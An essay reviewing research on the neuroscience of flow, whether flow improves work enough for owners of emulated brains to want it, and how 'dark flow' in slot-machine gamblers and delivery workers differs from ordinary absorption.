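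In *Enhanced functional connectivity between the default mode network and executive control network*, Barnett and Vasiu (2026) review nine studies and conclude that during flow the default mode network is less active but more closely connected to the regions that control attention. Both can be true because a region can be less active on average while its small rises and falls match those of another region more closely. They think this arrangement lets ideas arise freely while attention keeps them useful.

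The evidence that some brain activity quiets during flow is better than the evidence that the default and control networks cooperate during it. Two of the nine studies bear directly on that cooperation, but one scanned people thinking up creative ideas, the other scanned people at rest, and neither tried to produce flow. The cooperation may therefore come from inventing things, which a jazz guitarist does in flow and a proofreader mostly doesn't, rather than from flow itself.

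Averaging brain activity over several minutes may also hide what distinguishes flow from other states. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of flow experience* describes recordings from 43 people who played the rhythm game Thumper for 25 minutes, with separate four-minute stretches of flow, boredom and frustration. Six brief patterns of activity across the scalp accounted for most of the variation in all three states. If the same six patterns make up both flow and boredom, the two states must differ largely in how often each pattern occurs, how long it lasts and what follows it. Eldaly, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Symphony of Flow Experience*, similarly describe flow as "metastable" activity across the whole brain, which means that it settles into one pattern for a while and then moves on. They contrast this with earlier attempts to find a static or local pattern. On their model, flow has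 no single pattern of brain activity that an engineer could copy.

*Forgetting ourselves in flow* (Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why the sense of self fades in flow. It uses active inference, according to which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report, and people both act and revise their beliefs to keep those predictions accurate. In doing so, they minimise free energy, an upper limit on how surprising the input is, given the person's model of the world. Each prediction has a weight, or precision, that reflects how reliable it seems, and paying attention to something means giving it more weight.

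According to the theory, a person in flow gives very high weight to predictions about what their actions will bring about and how they will unfold. A climber expects the rock under her fingers and, after that, the next move. Because the climb is demanding and keeps changing, it takes all her attention and leaves none for considering what else she might do later. One dancer said, "I do not need to think a few steps ahead." That kind of planning often involves picturing oneself, as when someone imagines lying on a beach next summer, so the picture disappears when the planning stops. The climber is still aware of her body as the thing doing the climbing, which would explain how people can lose themselves and still feel in control.

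This theory is supported by interviews but no new experiment. It does suggest that silencing self-reflection wouldn't be enough to produce flow. As Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues point out, people spend most of their lives not thinking about themselves as objects, and most of life isn't flow. The engineer would also have to give high weight to the proofreader's predictions about her own reading. That weight is justified in a skilled reader, but if the engineer fixed it, the proofreader would trust her predictions just as much when they were wrong.

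### What the scans cannot show

Most of these experiments use the standard laboratory design, which counts people as in flow when the task matches their skill. Alameda and colleagues object that people often do such tasks without being in flow. Doing sums in a noisy scanner, in blocks of about three minutes, seems especially unlikely to absorb anyone. In one of the better experiments they review, 29 regular players spent an hour on a shooting game and then marked the periods when they had been in flow. On average, these periods added up to about eight minutes per player, or 13.9 per cent of the time. If regular players are in flow for only about a seventh of an hour of gaming, some people may not enter flow during three minutes of arithmetic.

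People tend to try hardest at tasks matched to their skill, so a difference in frontal activity could reflect effort rather than flow. Researchers also cannot infer a feeling from which region is active, because most regions have many functions. Ulrich's group took activity in one frontal region as a sign of control, but that region is also active when people do hard sums.

The results don't agree well enough to give an engineer a target. Three groups measured oxygen in the frontal lobes of people playing Tetris. Two, with 15 and 20 players, found more activity when the difficulty suited the player, but the third, with 35, found no link with flow. The 25 studies in the review had 471 participants in total, an average of about 19 per study.

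One of the studies shows how an engineer might fail to sustain flow by holding the wrong brain signal steady. Eleven experienced runners ran for six hours, stopping every hour for recordings. Their flow rose during the first hour and fell between the first and third hours. A brain rhythm called beta fell during the first hour and then stayed low, perhaps because it could go no lower. An engineer who noticed only that beta fell as flow rose, and so held beta low, would have reproduced the condition in which these runners' flow declined.

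### Attempts to produce flow

To find out whether particular brain activity causes flow, researchers have to change that activity and see whether flow changes too. Several have tried this by passing weak electric currents through the scalp.

Gold and Ciorciari (2019), in *A Transcranial Stimulation Intervention to Support Flow State Induction*, used a current meant to quieten the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and excite a region at the back right of the head. Eleven regular players of shooting games had two sessions a week apart, one with 20 minutes of the current and one with a sham that stopped after 30 seconds. Another 21 people, who rarely played games, played Tetris with either the real current or the sham. The regular players' average flow ratings rose by 0.37 points after real stimulation and 0.08 after sham. The Tetris players' average ratings rose by 0.27 after real stimulation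 and fell by 0.13 after sham.

The Tetris players also cleared about three and a half more lines after real stimulation, so they may have felt more flow because they were playing better. That explanation fits the regular players less well, since their performance didn't detectably improve. But there were only 11 of them, and the statistical test seems to have treated repeated ratings from the same player as if they came from different people, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is.

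In a second experiment that Alameda and colleagues review, researchers aimed a current at the medial prefrontal cortex of 22 people doing sums. Overall, the current made no difference to their flow. The researchers then split the participants by how much flow they had reported under sham stimulation, and found signs that the current had helped the low-flow half. This is weak evidence, because people picked for a low score on one day tend to score higher on another even without treatment.

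Experimenters at Leiden University tried to influence norepinephrine by fitting 32 students with an earpiece that stimulates a branch of the vagus nerve. This nerve carries signals to the brainstem, and stimulating it should excite the locus coeruleus. The students judged the emotions of people in photographs, with real stimulation in one session and sham stimulation in another. On a seven-point scale, their absorption averaged 3.97 with real stimulation and 4.36 with sham. Their sense of fluency and control didn't differ detectably between sessions.

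So more norepinephrine may mean less absorption. The experimenters' explanation, that bursts reset attention, seems to conflict with the theory that strong bursts keep people on task. The difference might be timing, since the device switched on and off every 30 seconds whatever photograph the student was looking at, so any norepinephrine it released was unrelated to the task. But nobody measured norepinephrine, or even pupil size, and there is doubt about the method. *Influence of transcutaneous vagus nerve stimulation on cardiac vagal activity* (Borges, Laborde and Raab, 2019) reports three experiments, with about 61 people each, in which this kind of stimulation affected the nerve's control of the heart no more than sham stimulation did. It could still affect the brainstem, which the researchers did not measure.

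Drugs would be a more precise tool, and van der Linden and colleagues call for experiments that use them to separate the effects of norepinephrine, dopamine and serotonin. For now, the only evidence that anyone can increase flow from outside is a rise of a few tenths of a point in 32 game players, and nobody has come close to keeping flow at a raised level.

### Freezing the signal, or only the baseline

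An engineer could control the signals in an emulated brain far more precisely than an electrode on the scalp can control those in a biological one. The crudest way to hold an emulation in flow directly would be to fix each signal at its average during flow. Suppose that when the proofreader is in flow, her norepinephrine is usually at 5 units but jumps to 9 when she sees a possible error, which is a tenth of the time. The average is 5.4. If the engineer fixes it there, a scan that averages over several minutes will look the same as one taken during flow. But a misspelt name will now get the same response as a correct one, so she will presumably proofread badly. On the norepinephrine theory, absorption partly consists of responding strongly to what matters and weakly to everything else, so she would not be absorbed even though her average norepinephrine matched that of flow.

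A better engineer would hold only the baseline constant, at its intermediate level, and leave the bursts alone. Real errors would still trigger bursts, and her attention would still move from line to line. This would remove only the slow drift that ends in boredom or in looking for something else to do.

There is a good case that this would still be flow. Coffee indirectly raises dopamine and holds off fatigue, yet we still consider a reader who has drunk some to be truly absorbed in her book. People in flow already don't wonder whether to stop, so the hold would prolong something that flow does by itself. And if an emulation feels what its original would have felt in the same brain state, a baseline kept steady by an engineer should feel the same as one kept steady by a good book.

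In ordinary flow, the baseline stays level because the task still seems worth the effort. Holding the baseline level artificially wouldn't preserve that judgement, which also involves the nucleus accumbens and other parts of the dopamine system. If the proofreader were given a hopelessly garbled chapter, she might recognise that the work was pointless and be unable to take her mind off it. That would feel like being stuck, and she would probably find it a strain. To prevent this, the engineer would have to make the chapter seem worth the effort, and then alter her sense of control, since she would otherwise notice that she was failing. Each further change would make her state depend less on the page, and eventually she could be in flow while looking at a blank one.

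A dull page raises a different problem because it gives the bursts nothing to respond to. If an index contains no errors and nothing that looks like one, fixing the baseline only leaves her ready to react. The engineer could trigger the bursts artificially, but then correct entries would seem suspicious to her and she would start querying them. Otherwise the publisher has to give her texts with enough in them to find, which again means arranging her tasks. A direct hold can therefore stop her from leaving a task that already absorbs her, but it can't make an unsuitable task absorbing without spoiling the proofreading.

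An owner that cared only about the emulated reader's experience could do better by recording everything her brain did during forty minutes of real flow and replaying exactly the same sequence, including every burst, for ever. Nothing in the brain studies suggests that a replay would feel any different from the first time. But each replay would repeat the whole episode, including her reading of page 212, so this would be a state restart.

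It is uncertain how far a fixed baseline could carry someone past the point where she would naturally have stopped. If researchers had a drug that steadied the baseline without affecting the bursts, they could test this in ordinary people by repeating Gilzenrat's experiment, letting the questions become impossible, and seeing when people pressed the button. If people carried on and said afterwards that they had been in flow, fixing the baseline would look promising. If they carried on but said it had been a struggle, the drug would have kept them from quitting without making the flow last longer.

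## Whether flow improves work enough for employers to want it

Bostrom expects competition to push owners of emulated workers towards whichever mood is most productive, however it feels. Owners would then keep workers in flow only if the workers did better work in flow than in other states, by enough to repay the cost of arranging it.

### The 500 per cent claim

The popular claim that people in flow are 500 per cent more productive has reached scientific journals. *A Review on the Role of the Neuroscience of Flow States* (Gold and Ciorciari, 2020) attributes it to a ten-year longitudinal study by Cranston and Keller. If the claim were true, employers would have a very strong reason to want flow.

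In the McKinsey Quarterly article *Increasing the ‘meaning quotient’ of work*, Cranston and Keller describe workshops they ran for more than 5,000 executives over about ten years. They asked the executives to remember performing at their peak with a team and to estimate how much more productive they had been then than on average. The most common answer from senior executives was five times. Nobody measured output or followed the executives over time. The executives were also comparing their best performance, as they remembered it, with their average, which would produce a large gap whether or not flow contributed.

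The fivefold figure can't be true of everyone who gave an estimate. Someone five times as productive at her peak as on average can spend at most a fifth of her time there, because that fifth would account for all her work. But some executives said they were at their peak as much as half of the time, and they can't have been more than twice as productive then as on average.

### Races and video games

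*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between flow states and performance* (Harris, Allen and colleagues, 2021) provides much better evidence. It pooled 22 studies of sport and computer games, with 2,521 participants, and left out any in which people rated their own performance. Most of the studies measured performance by results such as finishing times, rankings or points. The correlation between flow and performance was 0.31 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 0.38), and it was almost the same for sport (0.32) as for games (0.30).

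So flow and performance share about 10 per cent of their variation. Suppose the number of errors that proofreaders catch in a long book has a standard deviation of ten. With the same correlation, a proofreader whose flow was one standard deviation above average would catch about three more errors than the average proofreader. An employer in a competitive market might well want that improvement, but it is far less than a fivefold gain.

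The studies averaged a fairly good 76.5 per cent on a quality checklist, but a study can score well without showing what caused what, and nearly all of these only compared questionnaire answers with the result of the event. Small studies with weak results also seem to be missing from the published record, and none of the 22 found that flow went with worse performance, so the true correlation may be lower than reported.

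In three of the studies, marathon runners who had more flow during the race did not finish any faster. In the third, runners who had more flow in training did finish faster, perhaps because people who enjoy training do more of it. Flow that led to more training would be valuable to a coach, but less so to the owner of an emulation, who can schedule its practice or copy someone who has already practised.

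### Whether flow comes before or after doing well

Doing well may cause flow, or may make people remember more of it than they had. Harris and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which Brewer and colleagues gave people false praise for their performance at following a moving target. Those who received the praise said they had been more focused and more confident during the task, regardless of how well they had done. Athletes who have just won may likewise report more flow on a questionnaire than they had.

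The order of events is a little easier to see in *The link between flow and performance is moderated by task experience* (Palomäki, Tammi and colleagues, 2021). Eighteen people each steered a cube through a course of 2,000 obstacles 40 times over eight sessions. They improved quickly at first and then more slowly. Their flow depended on whether a run was better than their earlier ones would predict, and this link grew stronger with experience. Flow had little to do with how fast the run was. The players saw their time, their collisions and their ten best runs before they rated their flow, so some of the flow they reported may have been pleasure at a good score.

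If flow comes from beating one's own expectations, it can't easily be permanent. The proofreader's expectations will catch up with her skill unless someone keeps them low. Her publisher also wants her to be equally good every day, but on days when she does only as well as she expected, she would have no more flow than usual.

Researchers would have to increase flow without making the task easier or telling people they had done well to show that flow improves performance. Melnikoff and colleagues came close with a rigged tile game, in which people pressed faster in the more absorbing versions. But success was also worth more in those versions, which could explain the faster pressing on its own.

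### Whether the best workers have the most flow

Employers can end up selecting for flow even if it doesn't cause good work, as long as the best workers also have the most flow. If the correlation of 0.31 held across workers, employers who copied the best ones would get copies with a good deal of flow.

That is probably too optimistic, because almost all the studies in the meta-analysis measured flow during one event. The winner of a race may be a better runner than the others or may be having a good day, and a copy of the runner gets only the lasting ability. With state restart, though, the owner could save the runner on the good day.

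Only a few studies compare performance with flow proneness, and their results conflict. Among 40 cricketers in the meta-analysis, flow-prone players had higher batting averages. But the players' belief in their own ability accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in their flow, so perhaps good batsmen have more flow because they feel capable. Marty-Dugas, Howes and Smilek (2020) found in *Sustained attention and the experience of flow* that flow-prone people had more flow during a test of attention but did no better on it, so an employer who wanted good results on that test would have no reason to copy flow-prone people.

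### Work that only feels effortless

Two experiments suggest that people working in flow are making an effort but don't feel much of it. If the work were as effortless as it feels, they could presumably keep it up for longer.

In *Flow State Requires Effortful Attentional Control but Is Experienced Effortlessly* (2024), Pujol, Lemercier and Caroux had people play a puzzle game that was too easy, well matched to their skill or too hard. People at the matched level had the most flow. Judging by pupil size and changes in heart rhythm, they worked as hard as the people at the hardest level, but they felt they were making less effort.

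The gap was wider in *Is flow really effortless?*, in which Harris, Vine and Wilson used a car-racing simulator. Drivers were most absorbed, kept their gaze most focused and, by the physical measures, worked hardest when the difficulty matched their skill. Yet the effort they reported kept rising through the hardest level. Pupils and heartbeats also respond to excitement, so neither experiment measured effort alone. But the results agree well enough to cast doubt on the idea that flow lets people work without tiring.

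An owner might be very pleased with workers who try hard without noticing the effort. The workers may like it too, at least for an hour. But for humans it has a drawback, because feeling effort is one of the things that prompt people to take a break.

### Checking for errors

Proofreading resembles a standard attention test called the d2, in which people look along rows of similar letters and cross out each *d* that has two dashes. In *How optimal is the “optimal experience”?* (2026), 110 people took this test and then answered questions about flow and how demanding they had found the work. Those who reported more flow did slightly better, apparently by working faster, since they were no more accurate. They were also less frustrated and viewed their effort more favourably, although the work didn't exactly feel effortless.

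A proofreader like this would get through more pages in flow but miss the same share of the errors. That would help a publisher with a backlog of cheap paperbacks, but it would be much less useful for the last check of a medical textbook, when the publisher would pay for another hour to find one more wrong dose.

Marty-Dugas and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They used a very dull test in which people press a key whenever a digit appears, except for one particular digit. People who stop paying attention soon press the key for that digit too. Those who reported more flow made fewer of these mistakes, and the link was stronger in the second half of the test. So flow might help someone get through a long index without drifting off. *Optimizing Cognitive Performance During Vigilance Through Flow Enhancement*, a theoretical paper, proposes that flow could delay the usual decline in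 performance on long monitoring tasks.

The two tests may measure different failings. A reader can miss an error because her mind has wandered, or because she is reading attentively but too fast. Flow may well prevent the first kind of miss but not the second. However, both studies are correlational, and people who notice that they made few mistakes may conclude that they were in flow.

### Looking for new ideas

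People have linked flow to creativity since Csikszentmihalyi observed painters at work. But a painter at the easel is often carrying out an idea they already have. Coming up with the idea is different work, with no clear goal and little feedback.

Koivisto studied this earlier stage in *Experiences of absorption and smooth performance during flow* (2026). Four hundred people had 90 seconds each to think of creative uses for four everyday objects, such as an umbrella or a basket, and were told that quality mattered more than quantity. Afterwards they rated how absorbed they had been and how smoothly their thoughts had run. A language model trained on human judgements scored the ideas for creativity, and its scores agreed closely with those of three human raters.

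The two parts of flow, smoothness of thought and absorption, were associated with different results. Among equally absorbed people, those whose thoughts ran more smoothly had more ideas, but less creative ones. Greater absorption, at the same level of smoothness, was associated with ideas that were more creative but not detectably more numerous. The differences were small. One standard deviation more smoothness was associated with about 0.4 more ideas per object, compared with an average of about four, and with creativity about 0.1 points lower on a five-point scale. One standard deviation more absorption was associated with creativity about 0.1 points higher. Someone who had that much more of both would have more ideas of about the usual creativity, because the two effects on creativity would cancel out.

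Koivisto suggests that smooth thinking relies on obvious associations, which a creative person has to push aside. If so, smoothness should do the most harm with objects that readily bring many things to mind, like a football, but it did slightly more harm to creativity with the other objects. A simpler explanation is that obvious ideas come easily, so people who have a lot of them feel that the task is going smoothly. People also had less smoothness in this task than they said they usually had in their favourite activities, though about as much absorption, so the study can't show what full flow would do to their ideas.

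Flow may also worsen performance on the next task. Koivisto reports an experiment by Lavoie and Main (2024) in which people who had experienced flow in one task then did worse at generating ideas in an unrelated one. The meta-analysis could not have detected this effect, because its studies compared flow with performance in the same activity. If the effect is real, the proofreader might read a chapter well and then have trouble thinking of a better title for it. Her publisher could give that job to a copy of her that had not been reading. But if flow were permanent, every task would follow flow, including those that needed new ideas.

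### Knowing when to stop

Some of the most valuable decisions at work are decisions to stop. A proofreader who realises that the author has sent last year's draft by mistake should return the chapter, but if she is completely absorbed in correcting the commas, she may finish them first.

No experiment described so far tests this directly. But according to the norepinephrine theory, people in flow are not looking for anything better to do, so a person who never leaves flow may carry on with pointless work as long as the next step is clear.

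People can also miss when they have become too tired to work well. PsyPost's *Pupil size revealed to be a key indicator of cognitive fatigue* describes a study of video-game players. After an hour, casual players did better on a test of mental control. After two hours, both casual and dedicated players had become slower and less accurate, but their feelings of fatigue did not match the decline. Flow researchers often use absorbing activities like this, though playing for two hours doesn't prove that someone is in flow.

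An owner could deal with tiredness by monitoring the emulation's error rate and restarting it from a rested state, whether or not it felt tired. It would be harder to replace a proofreader's judgement that it is working on the wrong chapter. If the publisher has to pay a supervisor to notice such things, and the supervisor has to stay out of flow to do so, the publisher gains less from flow and not all of its workers can be in it.

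### Where the owner and the worker would want different things

The interests of employers and workers align most closely in fast work with clear goals and quick feedback, such as steering a vehicle, playing a match or reading a straightforward text against a deadline. In such work, absorption and smoothness both seem to go with better results, and the worker probably enjoys herself.

For creative work, an owner might prefer a worker who is absorbed but finds the thinking slow and awkward. For a final check, the owner might prefer one who distrusts her own fluency and reads every line twice. Neither would have flow's sense of effortless control. They might still find the work satisfying, as many careful people do, but flow would not be the reason.

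The evidence that enjoyment improves performance is weaker still. About half of the studies in the meta-analysis used a questionnaire that measures smoothness and absorption but not enjoyment. Two studies of people playing Tetris measured involvement and enjoyment instead, and neither found a significant link with performance, though they could easily have missed one because they deliberately varied the difficulty. Still, an owner would find little reason in this literature to pay for enjoyment, except that it can keep people practising.

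People can also perform very well in states other than flow. Sports psychologists describe one they call "clutch", in which athletes deliberately raise their effort when the situation demands it. In a study of 23 competitive video-game players, the winners reported more anxiety than the losers but no more flow. This is very weak evidence that the anxious fixation Bostrom describes could rival flow, and nobody has compared the two over a full day's work.

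Even an owner convinced that flow helps would probably want it for only some work. A publisher might have one copy of an emulated proofreader read each book quickly, in flow, and start a second copy in a slower, more suspicious mood to look for errors the first had missed. A publisher that cared more about accuracy would give more of the running time to the second copy.

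## Absorption that is assigned or hard to leave

A publisher that runs one copy of its emulated proofreader in flow and another in a suspicious mood decides how both will spend the day, whereas the climbers and painters Csikszentmihalyi studied decided for themselves. If people can enter flow only during voluntary activities, an owner can't impose it, however well it understands the emulated brain.

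Doing a task voluntarily can mean choosing it, thinking it worth doing while doing it, whoever's idea it was, or being able to stop. A student revising for a compulsory exam hasn't chosen the exam, but may think the work worthwhile and can stop at any time. Someone who chooses to enter a casino may want to go home hours later and still keep playing.

### Choosing the task

In *A framework for neurophysiological experiments on flow states*, Durcan, Holland and Bhattacharya (2024) argue that the freedom to choose an activity helps bring about flow, and that brain researchers have mostly neglected this factor. Csikszentmihalyi's first interviewees had given much of their lives to activities they had chosen, whereas people in a laboratory play Tetris or do sums because a researcher tells them to. Durcan and colleagues suspect that researchers in some of these experiments recorded a different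 state and called it flow, which would help explain why the experimental results conflict.

The framework rates activities by how much freedom a person has after starting. The pace can be relaxed or pressured, the feedback can come partly from the person's own judgement or only from the task, and the strategy and goals can each be open or fixed. Tetris allows little freedom on any of these scales, and abstract painting allows a lot. Climbing is in between, since climbers can choose their route but can't change the rock. Proofreading is closer to Tetris, because the goal and most of the rules are fixed.

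This freedom is separate from choosing the task. Plenty of people choose to play Tetris, which allows little of it, while a composer working to a commission is still free to write almost anything. The same activity can also offer more freedom to one person than to another. Durcan and colleagues mention successful painters who hire assistants to produce their pictures according to set rules.

The evidence that freedom helps people reach flow is mostly correlational. In a survey of 1,709 adults that Durcan and colleagues cite, people experienced flow more often in creative activities than in sport. A review of adventure sports found that pressure to hurry hindered flow. But creative activities differ from sport in many ways besides freedom, and enjoyment may itself make people feel freer.

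To test whether choice matters, an experiment would have to give some people a choice and withhold it from others. Some researchers let participants pick a task that interests them, hoping for more flow, but Durcan and colleagues say evidence that this works is lacking. In the diamond-collecting game described earlier, players chose their own pace only in the flow version, so nobody can tell whether they liked having the choice or just the pace.

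*Reward Salience and Choice in a Controlling Context* describes a cleaner method. The experimenters let a randomly selected half of the participants choose their test and chose for the other half. The tests were nearly identical, so participants with a choice could not pick one that suited them much better. Asking both halves about flow afterwards would show whether choosing matters in itself. However, choosing between such similar tests is a much smaller choice than the one the emulated proofreader lacks, which is whether to read proofs at all.

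### Flow in tasks that people did not choose

People can become absorbed in work that someone else has set them. The psychology students were often in flow while practising for their compulsory statistics exam, and employees were in flow at least as much at work as in active leisure. Hundreds of people online became absorbed in the tile game, which they would presumably never have sought out.

However, the students had enrolled on a degree, the employees had taken a job, and the online players had signed up for an experiment they could leave. So the evidence suggests that people can become absorbed in a task they didn't choose if they have accepted the situation it comes with. Nobody has tested people who chose neither the task nor the situation, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it.

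Endorsing the task seems to matter more, at least for whether flow is good to have. The pager studies and surveys found that people enjoy a challenge more when they want to do the activity, and that satisfaction with life is more closely related to wanting to do the work than to being absorbed in it. Joe Kramer, the contented welder, probably had little say over which railway car he repaired next, but he thought the work was worth doing well.

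Some of the absorption people report in assigned work may also be clutch, the effortful state that athletes enter under pressure. Durcan and colleagues think fast arcade games, with their fixed goals, produce something closer to clutch than to flow. A proofreader with a page quota and no say in the deadline might well experience more clutch than flow.

If the publisher copied a woman who likes proofreading, the copy would probably endorse most of the chapters she was sent, and could then enter flow while working on them even though she hadn't chosen them. The main difference between her and the students and office workers is that she couldn't leave. Compulsive gamblers come closest to that experience.

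### Gamblers who play to keep playing

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied gambling in Las Vegas on several long visits between 1992 and 2007. Her book *Addiction by Design* (2012) opens with Mollie, a hotel reservations clerk who played video poker in two-day binges, spent whole pay cheques and cashed in her life insurance. Mollie said she played to stay in "that machine zone where nothing else matters", not to win. MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction* quotes Schüll on a player who was irritated by wins because she had to wait while the machine added up the jackpot.

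In an earlier article, *Digital Gambling* (2005), Schüll describes how little the players eventually had to do. Video poker first attracted many of them because it let them make decisions, unlike the old slot machines. Experienced players played up to 900 hands an hour. Sharon, who had trained as a doctor, said she eventually stopped looking at the cards and just pressed the buttons in order, watching her credits go up and down. Some Australian machines have a button that makes the game play itself. Players in South Carolina got the same result by jamming the play button down with a toothpick.

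These players test whether flow needs a task that someone can do well or badly, because they were deeply absorbed in something that, by the end, required no skill. The informational theory of flow could explain this if they still cared how each hand turned out, but Sharon said she didn't mind whether the machine took coins or paid them out, as long as she could keep playing.

It is doubtful whether these players were in flow, though they were certainly absorbed. Some felt in control, and one said the reels seemed to stop under her influence, but Sharon said she eventually gave up even the delusion of control. As for enjoyment, Mollie asked herself, "Is it about enjoyment? No. Is it about being trapped? Yes". So when the skill disappeared, the players stayed absorbed and strongly wanted to continue, but lost most of the other features of flow. An engineer who fixed an emulation's attention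 without giving it a suitable task might produce much the same state.

Schüll found most of her interviewees through Gamblers Anonymous and a clinic where she interned. They were looking back on something that had damaged their lives, and a contented player would have had no reason to be there. Not all compulsive gamblers describe the zone as calm. In *I want control and I imagine I have it*, a Swedish interview study, participants recalled shouting at themselves and feeling torn between competing inner voices while they played. Another of Schüll's gamblers, Katrina, said that part of her mind stayed "sharp and aware" during play but could do little to help.

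### Measuring dark flow

Psychologists at the University of Waterloo call this kind of absorption "dark flow", short for "the dark side of flow", a phrase from the title of a 2009 study of dependence among big-wave surfers. For *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017) set up a simulator inside a real slot-machine cabinet in the lobby of an Ontario casino. They analysed results from 136 people who played slot machines at least once a month and were not in treatment for gambling.

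Each person played two games of 250 spins. Every spin cost 20 cents, and both games returned 92.4 per cent of the stakes. In one game, players bet all 20 cents on a single line of symbols and had 237 losses and 13 wins. In the other, they bet one cent on each of 20 lines and had 168 plain losses, 33 wins and 49 "losses disguised as wins", in which the machine returned less than the stake (15 cents, for example) but played the sounds and animations of a win. Players therefore saw and heard a win on about a third of the spins in the 20-line game, compared with about a twentieth in the single-line game.

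A hidden sensor measured how hard players pressed the button for the next spin, as a sign of excitement. They pressed as hard after disguised losses as after small wins, and less hard after plain losses. About three-quarters preferred the 20-line game. A publisher could copy this method by congratulating its proofreader on catches that don't matter.

After each game, the players answered five questions about dark flow, such as whether they had lost track of time or forgotten everything around them. They had also filled in questionnaires about gambling problems and depression. The table gives the correlations for the 20-line game and those from two later studies by the same laboratory.

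| Study | Players | Dark flow and gambling problems | Dark flow and depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 136 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Follow-up by Dixon's group | 129 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Kruger and colleagues | 110 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

In the last study, the link between dark flow and gambling problems remained but was much weaker, and the link with depression disappeared. Kruger, Dixon and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, attribute this to their method. They interrupted the game every 50 spins to ask what people were thinking about, which probably broke the flow that depressed players were seeking. Their sample also included only 13 people with severe gambling problems, compared with 39 in 2017, which would weaken that correlation. Both explanations are plausible, but for now the connection between dark flow and depression is uncertain.

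The interruptions did produce some evidence about relief. People who played the 20-line game first were thinking about the game at an average of 4.3 of the six interruptions. Those who started with the single-line game were thinking about it at an average of 3.3, and they were in a worse mood. Kruger and colleagues suggest that frequent celebrations keep a player's mind from wandering to unhappy subjects.

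The five questions measure only absorption, not control or enjoyment. In Kruger's study, players who were more absorbed tended to enjoy themselves more, with a correlation of 0.62. But in both studies, people with worse gambling problems were more absorbed than others and enjoyed the games no more. *Measuring the Slot Machine Zone with Attentional Dual Tasks* (2017) supports the finding about absorption without relying on players' own reports. Among experienced players, those with higher problem-gambling scores were more likely to miss targets at the edge of their vision while they played.

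None of these studies shows that dark flow causes gambling problems. People who gamble too much may become absorbed more easily because they have had so much practice.

### Hard games and delivery apps

Many video-game players describe being just as deeply absorbed, and are glad of it. *Struggle as Flow* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 reviews of three fighting games so difficult that players may die dozens of times before they beat one opponent. The reviewers blamed themselves for most of their failures and compared the fights to dancing. Many found the games relaxing. One, who had been depressed, recalled a state in which "the only thing that mattered was the present moment".

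That is very close to what Mollie said about the zone. But these players chose the game, thought it worth playing and acquired a skill, and they paid nothing extra to try again. Sun and colleagues selected reviews that other players had voted helpful, by people who had played for more than 50 hours, so they heard from devoted fans and not from players who had given up in disgust. The reviews can't show how common such experiences are, or what the reviewers neglected in order to play. But they suggest that absorption can relieve misery without being bad for someone.

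*Flowing in the net of disordered gaming*, an article about problematic gaming, also lists benefits of flow, including better concentration and learning. Flow seems more clearly connected with harm when a game keeps charging money. *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 2* looked at loot boxes, bundles of random rewards that players can buy. Players who used them had less flow in their games than those who didn't. Among users, however, those with more flow spent more and used loot boxes in riskier ways.

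Delivery apps are closer to the emulated proofreader's situation, because the absorbing activity is work and someone else profits from it. In *Angry and “productive”*, Dzero (2026) studied 1,385 worker reviews of DoorDash, Uber Eats and Instacart and 1,075 Reddit posts. Of the 982 reviews by people still working for the companies, 338 were emotional complaints that the job barely covered its costs or lost them money. On Reddit, drivers compared the apps to slot machines, since a well-paid order may arrive after many bad ones. Some found it soothing to follow the instructions without thinking. In 11.5 per cent of the posts, the writers called themselves addicted.

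Dzero picked Reddit threads where people were discussing why they couldn't quit, so that figure can't be applied to delivery workers in general. Dzero also didn't measure flow. Some drivers who say they are addicted may keep driving mainly because they need money today and will pay for the worn-out car later. Still, the threads show that people can find work absorbing, resent it and keep doing it.

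### What makes these absorptions bad

Most of the harm that brings gamblers to a clinic happens outside the zone. Schüll lists job loss, debt, divorce, poor health and attempted suicide. One waitress she interviewed gambled away whole pay cheques and then worried that her children would have no money for school lunches.

An emulation with no body, debts or family would escape nearly all of this. It could work for seventeen hours without getting stiff or hungry, and no child would be waiting at home. But an emulation that had to pay for its own hardware could end up working at a loss, as some drivers do. And a copy of a woman with children would remember them and might miss them badly whenever it wasn't absorbed.

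The players in the casino experiments were not risking their own money, so their ratings give some idea of what the play is like without these harms. On a scale from 0 to 4, Kruger's players rated their good feelings at about 1.9 and their bad feelings at roughly 1. A short session without the financial harm was therefore mildly pleasant for ordinary regulars. That is some evidence that the absorption itself isn't bad, though 600 spins take far less time than a two-day binge.

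It is harder to say whether relief from misery is a harm. For a depressed gambler, the relief ends with the session, and the losses give her more to be depressed about. An emulation permanently in flow would never return to its misery, so it would seem better off than the gambler. But its owner would have no reason to find out why it was miserable or to do anything about it. The publisher could copy the proofreader on the day after her mother's funeral and get a good day's proofreading from the copy, which would still have all her grief if the flow ever failed.

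An emulation might feel trapped even without any debts. Mollie and Katrina did not endorse what they were doing, and Katrina was at least partly aware of this at the time. An emulation that was absorbed in the same way and could not stop would be badly off even if it lost nothing. Kruger and colleagues suspect that something about dark flow itself is harmful, since it helped to predict gambling problems even after they controlled for depression, inattention and proneness to boredom. But it explained only another 3.2 per cent of the variation, and because the study measured harm by gambling problems, it can't show that dark flow would be bad for someone who had no such problems.

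An engineer could presumably silence the part of the mind that objects. The proofreader would then endorse her work all day, but because the engineer had caused that approval, it would be poor evidence that the work was good for her. We can ask humans about an activity between sessions. Mollie went to Gamblers Anonymous every Wednesday, while the players of hard games wrote glowing reviews. Permanent flow has no breaks in which to ask. The publisher could let one copy come out of flow for a week and ask whether she wanted to go back, which would be a fairer test than anything she said while absorbed. The other copies would benefit only if the publisher acted on her answer.

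### Whether flow excuses bad conditions

If people can find flow in almost any job, an employer might leave the job as it is and tell the workers to enjoy it more. Csikszentmihalyi invites this worry with examples such as Joe Kramer, who was happy in a plant that was freezing in winter. He thought that workers should look for challenges in a dull job and improve their skills, that employers should redesign jobs to offer more flow, and that neither step would achieve much alone. He also warned that flow can be addictive, leaving the self "captive of a certain kind of order" and unwilling to cope with the rest of life.

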